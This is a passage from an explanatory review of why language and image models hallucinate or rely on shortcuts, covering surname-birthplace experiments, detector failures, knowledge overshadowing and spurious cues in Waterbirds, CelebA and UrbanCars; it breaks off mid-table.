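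Models differ far more in how often they guess than in how often they answer correctly. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from that test's results page, and those for the other three models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Fable 5.2's hallucination rate and Opus 5.5's accuracy are calculated from their net scores of 67 and 48.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
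|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | About 57% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 65% | 50% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% |

Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, but it also gives about six times as many wrong answers as Argon, which answers the fewest correctly of the four. Fable 5.2 still gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5, despite a higher hallucination rate, because there are fewer questions it can't answer. GPT-6.2 Astra is also accurate but guesses often: Artificial Analysis reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that the model's accuracy was second only to Fable 5.2's and its hallucination rate was 59%.

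A low hallucination rate doesn't require a large model. LFM3-1.7B, tiny by current standards, has a rate of 8%, lower than Carbon's 11% in the table. The rate can also change quickly between models from the same developer. On the earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

If Fable 5.2 kept its accuracy but guessed as rarely as Argon, its wrong answers would fall from 12% of all questions to less than 1%. In practice it might lose some accuracy, because a model that guesses less may also decline questions it would have answered correctly.

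## Surnames and birthplaces: a misleading pattern of adjustable strength

A model needs some sign that it lacks the answer to a question before it can decline to answer. Uncertainty can serve as that sign for a stranger's birthday, because all dates are about equally likely. But if surnames correlate with birthplaces, a model can predict a birthplace with high confidence for someone who never appeared in its training data.

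Wang and colleagues studied this problem in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, using biographies of 20,000 invented people with the same six attributes as Allen-Zhu and Li's. With probability ρ, a person's surname determines an attribute such as their birth city. Otherwise, a program picks at random from all the cities.

Pretraining used the biographies of 10,000 of these people and left out those of the other 10,000. Each person in the pretraining group had 50 descriptions, and training ran for four epochs, for a total of 200 exposures per person. The models then learned to answer questions from 30 question-and-answer pairs about each of 5,000 people in that group.

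### What a surname is worth

Suppose there are 200 equally common birth cities, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. For someone with a given surname, the linked city has probability p = ρ + (1 − ρ)/200, and each of the other 199 has probability q = (1 − ρ)/200. The uncertainty that remains once we know the surname is

H(city | surname) = −p log₂ p − 199 × q log₂ q

| ρ | Surname's city is right | Uncertainty left (bits) | Value of the surname (bits) |
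|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 7.64 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 4.80 | 2.84 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 3.16 | 4.48 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 1.23 | 6.42 |

At ρ = 0.9, knowing a person's surname removes 84% of the uncertainty about their birthplace, whether or not that person is in the training data.

Using the surname also saves memory. Suppose the 10,000 people share 1,000 surnames. Storing every birthplace separately would take about 76,000 bits. Storing one city per surname takes 7,600 bits, and recording which people are exceptions and where they were born takes another 12,300. The total is about a quarter of the space needed to store every birthplace separately.

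Once a model has learned the links, it gains little by storing most individual birthplaces. Its loss on a birthplace is only 0.15 bits when the person fits the pattern but 11 bits when they don't, so training pushes strongly towards storing the exceptions. The model can give the right city for about 9,000 of the 10,000 people without storing their individual birthplaces. Its answer about a familiar person's birthplace may then look much like its answer for a stranger with the same surname.

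### Known people and strangers

To test the detectors, Wang and colleagues took 2,000 people from the training data and created strangers by changing those people's middle names. They asked the models where each person was born, and a detector had to separate answers about known people from answers about strangers. Surnames could not help because both groups had the same ones.

Three of the detectors used the probabilities of the model's output: its perplexity, its entropy, and its entropy within a short sliding window. A fourth used attention patterns, and the fifth was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but their AUROC fell as ρ rose and had dropped sharply by ρ = 0.9. The models also gave strangers the city linked to their surname more often at higher ρ. The same failure appeared in SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language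 model trained further on a mixture of web text and biographies.

In another experiment, the misleading cue was the wording of a question rather than part of a name. The researchers linked this wording to the attribute the question asked about. Perplexity separated known people from strangers almost perfectly without this link but failed badly when the link was strong, and most of the other detectors also got worse.

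Developers can also train a model to refuse. Wang and colleagues added questions about unseen people to the fine-tuning data, with "I don't know" as the correct answer, then tested the models on 5,000 known people and 5,000 other unseen people. As ρ increased, the models refused fewer questions about unseen people and gave fewer correct answers about known people. This happened at every model size tested, from 100 million to 1 billion parameters.

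In more detailed tests at a single moderate size, nearly all the accuracy lost on known people came from the models refusing questions they should have answered. They almost never gave a wrong answer about a known person, so the loss doesn't mean that they had forgotten these people. Stronger correlation therefore caused too many refusals for known people and too few for strangers.

Refusal training had a second weakness, even without any correlation. Learning to refuse questions about one attribute didn't help a model refuse questions about the others. Refusals always made up 12% of the fine-tuning data, so covering more attributes left fewer examples for each, and the refusal rate fell.

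### When the guess is right

These tests count every answer about a stranger as a hallucination, even if it names the city associated with the surname. The strangers with changed middle names have no true birthplace, so nobody can check the answers. But if the same program had generated their biographies, guessing from the surname would be right 90% of the time at ρ = 0.9, so only about a tenth of these answers would be hallucinations if a hallucination has to be false.

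The experiment therefore measures whether a detector can recognise that a model hasn't stored a fact, which is different from catching false answers. This is still useful, because someone who asks where a person was born usually wants a fact about that person, not a statistic about their surname. Whether the model should answer depends on how heavily errors are penalised. Under the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, a surname guess at ρ = 0.9 earns an average of 0.6 points if a wrong answer loses three points, but almost nothing if it loses nine.

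No detector could identify the 10% of answers that are wrong. Chance alone decides which people with a given surname were born elsewhere, so if the model doesn't know them, nothing in the question or the model distinguishes them from the rest. The best a model can do is assign the linked city a 90% probability.

Calibrated confidence of this kind would, in principle, be enough to pass the detection test. If a model gave strangers' birthplaces a probability of 90% and those of known people 99.9%, a threshold between the two would separate the groups perfectly. The detectors based on probabilities failed because the models' confidence about the two groups overlapped. Overconfidence about strangers could contribute to this overlap, since Zucchet and colleagues found such overconfidence even when names carried no information about the answer.

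### Why a model that generalises is confident about strangers

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation, using a much simpler kind of model. Its inputs are points spread evenly over a sphere, each labelled 1 or −1. Part of the sphere has a pattern, with 99% of the labels being 1 in one half of that part and −1 in the other. In the rest of the sphere, the labels are random, with 1 and −1 equally likely, so a model can only memorise them. Here ρ is the share of the sphere that has a pattern, whereas in the surname experiment it is the strength of the pattern.

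The model outputs a number whose sign is its answer and whose size is its confidence. The ideal output for a new point is the average label at that location. This is 0.98 where 99% of labels are 1 and the rest are −1, −0.98 where those proportions are reversed, and 0 where there is no pattern. A detector flags an answer as a hallucination if the confidence is below a threshold.

The paper analyses kernel regression, which makes predictions from an input's similarity to the training examples. A function called the kernel measures the similarity, and its bandwidth determines how close two inputs must be to count as similar. Training looks for the function f that minimises

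(1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²

The first term is the average squared error on the N training examples. The second penalises functions that change abruptly, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a large training set, three versions of this model have roughly the following confidence:

| Model | Pattern, training point | Pattern, new point | No pattern, training point | No pattern, new point |
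|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a penalty | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Very narrow kernel, no penalty | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Benign overfitting | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0 |

The model with a penalty learns the pattern and treats the coin flips as noise, so it doesn't memorise individual points. With a very narrow kernel, each training point affects only its immediate surroundings, so the model memorises every label and makes no confident predictions elsewhere. This makes detection trivial, but the model has learned no pattern.

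Benign overfitting means that a model fits every training label, including the noisy ones, and still predicts new cases almost as well as possible. A kernel can do this if it combines a broad part, which learns the pattern, with a small, sharp spike, which stores individual labels. Of the three models, this is the closest to a language model that has learned both general patterns and single facts. Where there is no pattern, the model is confident only about points it has seen, so a detector based on confidence works. Where there is a pattern, the model is also confident about new points, and the paper proves that any fixed threshold below 0.98 fails to flag these points once the training set is large enough. More data of the same kind can't fix this, because it brings the model's confidence closer to 0.98.

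If a detector works perfectly where there is no pattern but does no better than chance where there is one, its AUROC would be 1 − ρ/2. That is 75% when half the sphere has a pattern and 55% when nine tenths does. The researchers also trained small neural networks on such data, and the AUROC of a confidence-based detector fell steadily as ρ rose.

The theorem doesn't rule out every threshold. At training points the output is exactly 1 or −1, so with enough data a threshold of 0.99 would still separate them from new points. That gap would be hard to detect in a real model, where confidence varies for many other reasons. The theory also carries over only to extremely wide networks whose internal features barely change during training. It shows how good generalisation can make a confidence threshold fail, but doesn't prove that this happens in large language models.

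### Co-occurrence in released models

Nobody can set ρ in the training data of a released model, so Wang and colleagues instead used Wikipedia to measure how closely each question is associated with its answer. They divided the number of articles that mention the entities in both the question and the answer by the number that mention the entities in either. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B each question in the SimpleQA test ten times and took each model's most common answer.

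When this overlap was larger, the models rated their confidence higher and repeated the same answer more consistently. For the two smaller models, GPT-OSS and Qwen3, the researchers could also test detectors that need access to the model's internals or output probabilities. These detectors performed worse as overlap increased, and most barely beat chance in the group with the most overlap.

In one example, a model had to name the academic society that elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. It answered "Association for Computing Machinery", but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" has an overlap of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one.

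True answers also tend to appear alongside the subject of the question, so a large overlap doesn't prove that a model took a shortcut. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models for the directors of films and the performers of songs, and asked three of them for the birthplaces of basketball players. When ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) named the right director, a median of nine Wikipedia articles mentioned both the film and the director. For its wrong answers, the median was two. If confidence rises with overlap, part of the reason could therefore be that more of the answers are correct.

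Ni and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at wrong answers separately. They measured the correlation between overlap and confidence after accounting for the popularity of the question's subject and the answer. For ChatGPT's wrong answers, this correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, but only 0.04 for birthplaces. Basketball players and cities rarely appear in the same article, so overlap could have little effect. The model instead gave well-known cities, naming only about 13 different ones per 100 wrong answers, compared with around 80 different directors or performers.

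*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) provides more direct evidence, because the researchers intervened inside the models. A model might give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because it associates him with that city. If it gives Portland as the birthplace of the unknown Brenda Johnston, her name probably had little influence on the answer. To tell these cases apart, the researchers blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed an error as driven by an association if the predictions changed more than the average for correct answers.

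By this test, LLaMA-3-8B made 1,406 association-driven errors and 7,381 others on 12,293 questions. The detectors behaved very differently on the two kinds:

| LLaMA-3-8B | Association-driven errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of five detectors | 48–69% | 86–93% |
| Refused after training to refuse this kind of error | 33% | 82% |

The attention-based detector was bound to struggle because the researchers had selected association-driven errors for their dependence on attention to the subject. But a detector that used only the answer's probability scored 49%, no better than guessing. Training the model on the other errors didn't solve the problem either, because the model then refused 28% of the questions that led to association-driven errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly.

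Association-driven errors were also concentrated among well-known subjects. They made up about 29% of the wrong answers on the most popular third of subjects and 1% on the least popular third. A warning based on a subject's obscurity would miss most of these errors.

### Does scale help?

Wang and colleagues describe these hallucinations as immune to model scaling, but their experiment tests that claim only weakly. The refusal tests covered only a tenfold range of model sizes, and all these models had far more capacity than they needed, so extra capacity could hardly have helped. The attributes of 10,000 people hold about half a million bits, if they carry as much information as Allen-Zhu and Li's, while a model with 100 million parameters can store about 200 million bits.

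The experiment also kept the amount of data fixed. More exposures per person might make known people easier to recognise, whereas more people with the same surname links would mainly confirm the pattern. The experiment didn't test either change separately from model size, so the results can't show how data and parameters interact here.

Ni and colleagues compared larger Qwen2.5 models. For wrong answers about films, the correlation between overlap and confidence was 0.20 at 7 billion parameters, 0.22 at 14 billion and 0.23 at 32 billion. The correlation didn't weaken as the models grew, though this doesn't mean that larger models make as many errors.

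In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report that scale makes a related failure worse. Asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model may name Kim Jong Un because "North Korea" outweighs "singer". To study such errors, they trained models on sequences of random tokens. Pairs of prompts shared most of their tokens and differed in a few, which determined the answer. One version of the prompt appeared up to 100 times as often as the other. The researchers measured how often a model gave the common answer to the rare prompt, relative to how often it gave that answer correctly. This rate rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the imbalance:

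R = α log(P/P₀)

P is how many times more often the common version appears, and α and P₀ are fitted constants. The rate followed the same kind of line as the shared part of the prompt grew relative to the part that differed, and as the model grew. An earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), had found higher error rates in larger models after fine-tuning.

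The 2025 experiments used models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, but those above 2.8 billion came from other model families, so architecture may account for some of the trend. The result seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that larger models were better at learning rare tasks. However, their rare tasks used distinctive tokens, while the rare prompts in the 2025 experiments were almost identical to common ones. A larger model might be better at retaining rare material and still confuse it with very similar common material.

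### Facts that lose to an association

A surname misleads a model about people it hasn't learned about, but an association can also override facts it has learned. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists and a fact that ruled one out. For example, a model has to decide whether a physicist who did not formulate special relativity is Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi. The answer is Fermi, but relativity is associated with Einstein.

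The researchers also asked about the decisive facts separately. The last two columns below cover only the questions for which a model got both of these facts right.

| Model | All questions, less reasoning | All questions, more reasoning | Both facts known, less reasoning | Both facts known, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 34.5% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 19.0% | 2.6% |
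| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The figures are error rates. More computation when answering helped two models a lot and GPT-5.2 a little, but Gemini did slightly worse with it. Gemini's low error rates should be read with some caution because it helped write the questions.

Every model made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so fame didn't explain the errors. Hu and colleagues suspect that more specific associations did, such as the one between a person and an award, but they couldn't check how often these associations appeared in the training data.

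In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) invented 50 pairs of people who shared some facts, then trained three existing models further while varying how often one of the shared facts appeared with each person. The more unequal these frequencies were, the more the fact led the models to favour the person it had appeared with more often. The effect was about nine times as large in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2. This is evidence that frequency can cause such a preference, although the researchers trained only the last four layers of each model.

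Models can also follow associations over information in the question. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to visit a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, the error rate ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

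### What reduces these errors

Giving the model the relevant facts worked best. When Hu and colleagues included profiles of both scientists in the prompt, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting made no errors, and the worst made 3.4%. Outside evidence also improved detection. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, detectors based on uncertainty had an AUROC of 53–58%, while one that checked answers against both profiles reached 98.7%. In practice, it is hard to find the right evidence for an arbitrary question.

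Information about popularity can correct a model's confidence. Ni and colleagues estimated how likely an answer was to be correct from the popularity of the question's subject, the popularity of the answer, and the overlap between the two in Wikipedia. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254. This gives a user or a program a more reliable basis for rejecting answers, though it doesn't improve the answers themselves.

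Other methods look for the part of the question that is misleading the model. Zhang and colleagues hide individual words to find the ones the model is neglecting, then increase their influence on the answer. The method needs no further training, and it improved results on three tests of overshadowing and related errors by 13.1% to 27.9%.

Tong and colleagues instead remove the keyword that most affects the model's choice between two answers and ask the question again. This often corrects a wrong answer, but tends to make the model unsure of a right one. On questions about scientists where the model knew the relevant facts, the method detected errors with an AUROC of 91.0%. The size of a keyword's effect alone was not enough to identify errors, because correct answers depended just as strongly on single keywords.

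The keyword method needs two candidate answers and works best when the model has already learned the right one. The model has no stored birthplace for a stranger. Removing the surname could show that the model's guess depended on it, but the model would still have no way to determine where that person was born.

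## Hair colour, cars and backgrounds: misleading cues in image recognition

Image classifiers take shortcuts even when the picture contains the evidence that settles the answer, unlike a model that guesses a stranger's birthplace from a surname because it has no better evidence. For example, a classifier that has learned to judge by the background may label a duck photographed in a forest as a landbird.

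Researchers often use two image collections to test whether a model relies on misleading cues. In Waterbirds, the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. In CelebA, the model must tell whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. Most of the blond people are women, so gender can serve as a shortcut.

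Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model relies on a shortcut if few test pictures go against the cue. Researchers therefore group the test pictures by answer and cue, such as blond men, and report worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

### Memorised exceptions

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different sizes on both collections. They compensated for the rarity of some groups by giving pictures from those groups more weight in training, a method called reweighting. Once the networks were large enough to fit every training picture, making them larger lowered the average error on new pictures but raised the error on the group they classified worst.

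Their explanation is that large networks tend towards the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. Suppose a training set has 3,000 pictures of birds, and the background matches the bird in 2,700 of them but is misleading in the other 300. Suppose the bird's shape is harder to make out, so a rule based on shape gets 20% of the pictures in every group wrong. A small network can't memorise individual pictures, so it does best with the rule with the lower weighted error. A large network can fit all the pictures with either rule by memorising the ones that rule gets wrong.

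| Training set | Background rule gets wrong | Shape rule gets wrong | Small network uses | Large network uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 pictures, equal weights | 300 (10% of the weight) | 600 (20%) | Background | Background |
| All 3,000 pictures, exceptions weighted ninefold | 300 (50%) | 600 (20%) | Shape | Background |
| 300 matching pictures and the 300 exceptions | 300 (50%) | 120 (20%) | Shape | Shape |

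Reweighting makes the small network use shape, but it doesn't work on the large one. Once the large network has memorised the exceptions, its loss on them is almost zero, so multiplying that loss by nine has little effect. On new pictures in the same proportions, the small reweighted network is right 80% of the time in every group. The large one is right 90% of the time on average but always wrong when the background is misleading.

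The last row of the table shows why removing data can help. With 2,400 fewer matching pictures, the background rule leaves more exceptions to memorise than the shape rule does. Sagawa and colleagues found that large networks trained on such a reduced set did well on the worst group, although reweighting had failed. Storage wasn't the obstacle, since recording which 300 of 3,000 pictures are exceptions takes about 1,400 bits, which a few hundred parameters could hold at the usual 3.6 bits each.

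Reweighting requires group labels, as Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Effect of Model Size on Worst-group Generalization*. Without reweighting, both networks in the example use the background, and Sagawa and colleagues also found high worst-group error at every model size. So the finding doesn't mean that a developer who ignores the groups can avoid shortcuts by choosing a small network.

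Ordinary testing won't reveal the problem either. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off, for a linear model, between avoiding a spurious cue and doing well on new data where the cue still holds. In the example, a developer who compared average accuracy would choose the network that relies on the background.

### Why training finds the easier cue first

A model can favour a shortcut even when it has nothing to memorise. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a two-layer network that gets new examples at every training step. Each example is a list of d values, all 1 or −1. The right answer depends on whether the first two values differ, a rule known as XOR. The third value is the shortcut, which matches the answer in all but a small share λ of cases, and the remaining values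 are random.

The third value helps predict the answer by itself, but the first two help only when combined. The same need to combine values made it hard for image generators to learn rules about digits and brackets. Here it lets the shortcut grow faster early in training, because both features grow by a similar percentage at each step but the shortcut also gets a constant push that is larger by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of values per example. With 10,000 values, that factor is about 100.

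Once the network is confident about the examples that fit the shortcut, those examples produce hardly any further corrections, so the feature for the real rule, XOR, almost stops growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if exceptions become rare enough as d increases, the network classifies nearly all examples that fit the shortcut correctly and nearly all the others incorrectly. This happens even with enough data for the network to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

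With more exceptions, longer training can help. The shortcut stops growing when the network's confidence in it reaches about 1 − λ, or 90% if a tenth of the examples are exceptions. The exceptions still cause large errors, and correcting these strengthens the XOR feature. In simulations with enough exceptions, the network eventually learned XOR, but it kept the shortcut in a separate set of neurons. For a single idealised neuron, the XOR feature grows at the rate

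R = 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

This is 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions, 0.09 when 1% are and 0.014 when 0.1% are. If the XOR feature starts with a strength of 0.001, it takes about 4.6 times as long to overtake the shortcut with 1% exceptions as with 10%, and about 31 times as long with 0.1%. The compute needed to overtake a shortcut therefore depends heavily on how common exceptions are in the data.

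Longer training doesn't always remove the preference. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks trained on examples that form groups, such as waterbirds on water. If the centres of the groups lie in perpendicular directions at distance m from the origin, and the examples in each group have variance σ² around the centre, then a group that makes up a share π of the data has

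learning speed ∝ σ² + πm²

final influence = πm / (σ² + πm²)

In the bird example, the two matching groups each make up 45% of the data and the two groups of exceptions 5% each. With m = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the network learns the direction of a matching group 3.7 times as fast as that of a group of exceptions, and at the end of training the matching direction still has 2.5 times as much influence (0.82 against 0.33). More training wouldn't change this, because these influences already give the lowest average error. The imbalance lasts because the examples within each group vary. If the variance σ² were 0.001, the final influences would be almost equal.

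Lim and colleagues saw the same tendency in ResNet-18, an image network already trained on ImageNet. After further training on Waterbirds, it recognised 93% of the waterbirds on water but only 47% of those on land. On CelebA it recognised 83% of the blond women and 40% of the blond men as blond.

Pretraining did reverse the preference in one case, a task of telling dogs from cats. In the training set, 95% of the cats but only 5% of the dogs were dark. A network trained from scratch relied mostly on colour, whereas one pretrained on ImageNet relied mostly on species. ImageNet contains many dogs and cats, so the pretrained network already had features that distinguished them. The same pretraining wasn't enough for Waterbirds or CelebA, so pretraining probably helps only if it gives the network features for the distinction that the new task requires.

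### 194 vision-language models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tests whether much larger and more varied training sets teach models most of the distinctions they need. It covers 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, trained on between 13 million and 12.8 billion captioned pictures, mostly from the web.

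Vision-language models of this kind, the best known of which is CLIP, convert pictures and captions into lists of numbers. Training makes the lists similar when a picture and a caption belong together. To classify a picture, a program compares it with captions such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair" and picks the most similar one. The models get no training on the test task, so any shortcut they use comes from their original training data.

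Besides ImageNet and CelebA, the researchers used UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickups. The two misleading cues are the background, which is urban or rural, and an object next to the car, such as a traffic light or a cow. Car type, background and object combine to give eight groups, including country cars in a city scene with a city object.

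The table shows rank correlations across the models. A value of 1 means that ranking the models by size, for instance, gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. A value of 0 means the two rankings have no consistent relationship.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
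| Number of training pictures | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per picture | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Model size predicted ImageNet accuracy well but had almost no relationship with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Training set size was a fairly good predictor on all three tests. ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of performance on UrbanCars, with a correlation of 0.27. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31%, 74% and 86%.

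The number of patches measures how finely a model divides each picture. In seven matched pairs of models, using patches 32 pixels wide instead of 16 lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 6.8 points on average, but raised it slightly on CelebA.

Sarridis and colleagues also divided the UrbanCars pictures by which cues were misleading. When both cues fitted the car, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52. It fell to 0.49 when the background was misleading, 0.25 when the object was, and 0.16 when both were. The correlation between data size and accuracy stayed between 0.50 and 0.61 in all four groups. The researchers conclude that larger models get better at using context, which helps only when the context fits. But the correlation with model size was still slightly positive when both cues were misleading, so larger models were not generally worse on those pictures.

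### Do larger models rely more on shortcuts?

Large models are often trained on better data too, so the researchers looked for groups of models that differed only in size. They found 11 such groups and compared the models within each, 26 pairs in all. On average, the larger model in a pair scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars.

I don't think the drop on UrbanCars shows that size makes models more prone to shortcuts. The larger model did better in 12 pairs and worse in 13, and the changes were erratic. In one family, worst-group accuracy went from 72.8% to 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4% as the models grew. The average drop also depends on models trained on one dataset, Google's WebLI. These are the SigLIP and SigLIP2 models, which are variants of CLIP and make up five of the 11 groups. In all five, the largest model scored lower than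 the smallest. The average change was −14.9 points for the nine pairs in these groups and +1.5 points for the other 17.

The result also depends on the captions. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the tests with 80 caption templates instead of one, the correlation with UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19 for model size and from 0.41 to 0.49 for data size. Data size still had the stronger correlation, but model size now had a weak one.

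Worst-group accuracy can be low for reasons other than shortcuts. Models trained on the smallest dataset, with 13 million pictures, got only 3.8% of ImageNet right, so they had learned very little about recognising objects. Their worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 21%, although random guessing would give about 50%. They probably gave the same answer to most pictures, which would make at least one group score badly whatever the background. A similar bias towards one answer could explain some of the erratic results for larger models.

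The evidence therefore supports only the claim that making these models larger doesn't reliably protect them from misleading cues. None had more than 3.6 billion parameters, so the study can't rule out an improvement at larger sizes.

### More data or better data

Sarridis and colleagues give more credit to the training data, especially to curation, in which developers select pictures and captions instead of using everything they collect. Models trained on a curated set, DFNDR-2B, averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered set of similar size.

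Other comparisons are less favourable to curation. MetaCLIP2-2.5B is also curated, but models trained on it averaged only 49.7%. DFN-2B, from the same line of work as DFNDR-2B but without its additional "dataset reinforcement" step, averaged 62.8%. That leaves the extra step or the design of the models to explain most of the 25-point gap. The same researchers developed DFNDR-2B and MobileCLIP2, the model family with the highest average on UrbanCars, so it's hard to separate the effect of the extra step from that of model design.

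CommonPool, which comes in several sizes, gives a better idea of the separate effects of adding data and filtering it. DataComp-1B is a filtered set about the same size as CommonPool-1B.

| Training set | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, 13 million, unfiltered | 3.8% | 44.4% | 21.2% |
| CommonPool, 128 million, unfiltered | 23.8% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
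| CommonPool, 1 billion, unfiltered | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool, 12.8 billion, unfiltered | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |
| DataComp, 1 billion, filtered | 77.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% |

With a billion pictures, filtering raised ImageNet accuracy by 23 points and worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 28, but had no effect on UrbanCars. Going from 1 billion to 12.8 billion unfiltered pictures had much the same result. These figures are averages over a few models that may also differ in size and design, so the comparisons aren't controlled. Still, they suggest that much of the benefit of more data on UrbanCars comes from learning to recognise cars at all. After that, more web pictures may just repeat the link between pickups and the countryside. A filter that checks whether the caption fits the picture wouldn't remove this link either, since a photograph of a pickup on a farm can have an accurate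 caption.

### Classifying by generating

Developers can also change what the model has to learn. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given a picture, p(label | picture), and it can do this well from one or two cues. A generative classifier learns what pictures with each label look like, then works backwards with Bayes' rule:

p(label | picture) ∝ p(picture | label) × p(label)

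Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built generative classifiers from diffusion models. They add noise to a photograph, then have the model predict the noise twice, once with the label "blond" and once with "not blond". The classifier chooses the label that gives the smaller error, averaged over several samples of noise. The model has to account for the whole picture to predict the noise well, so it keeps learning about hair even after it has learned to use gender.

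For text, they trained a language model to predict each comment from a label placed before it. They trained all the models from scratch and compared both kinds of generative classifier with standard ones on five tests. The last two columns give accuracy on the worst group, on data from a new source, or both.

| Test | Familiar conditions, standard | Familiar conditions, generative | Hard cases, standard | Hard cases, generative |
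|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Tissue samples, new hospital | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images, later years | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better on the hard cases in all five tests, without needing information about which cues were misleading. The advantage was largest on Waterbirds. On CelebA, a simpler remedy, training the standard classifier on equal numbers of blond and non-blond people, reached 68.9%, almost the same as the generative classifier's 69.4%. On toxic comments, the generative classifier did better on the worst group but about 11 points worse under familiar conditions.

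The paper's title is too strong. The generative classifiers still made more errors on the worst groups, and in a simplified mathematical model Li and colleagues found that either type of classifier can do better, depending on the strength of the spurious correlation and the amount of noise in the other features. Generative classifiers also take more computation to use, because they must evaluate every possible label separately. This is manageable for two labels but demanding for ImageNet's thousand classes.

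### Everyday photographs and larger models

Chatbots that accept pictures are much larger than the CLIP-style models and can answer open questions about a scene. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects 124 misleading cues that affect these chatbots. For example, a person carrying ski poles may be walking instead of skiing, and someone may hold an umbrella in sunshine.

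The researchers started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions about pictures that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out errors that a spurious cue could explain. For each error, they generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, and kept the question if removing the cue raised the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This is good evidence that the cue matters, because the question and the right answer are the same for both sets of pictures.

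None of the 15 models tested got more than 35.0% of the 124 original questions right, although random guessing would score 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored between 68% and 85%. The scores are below chance partly because the questions were selected from those GPT-4o had already got wrong. GPT-4o had the lowest score, 17.3%. The generated pictures are a fairer test, and on those the best model, o4-mini, scored 50.5%.

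Larger models did better on the generated pictures in three pairs from the same families, but not consistently on the originals:

| Smaller and larger model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
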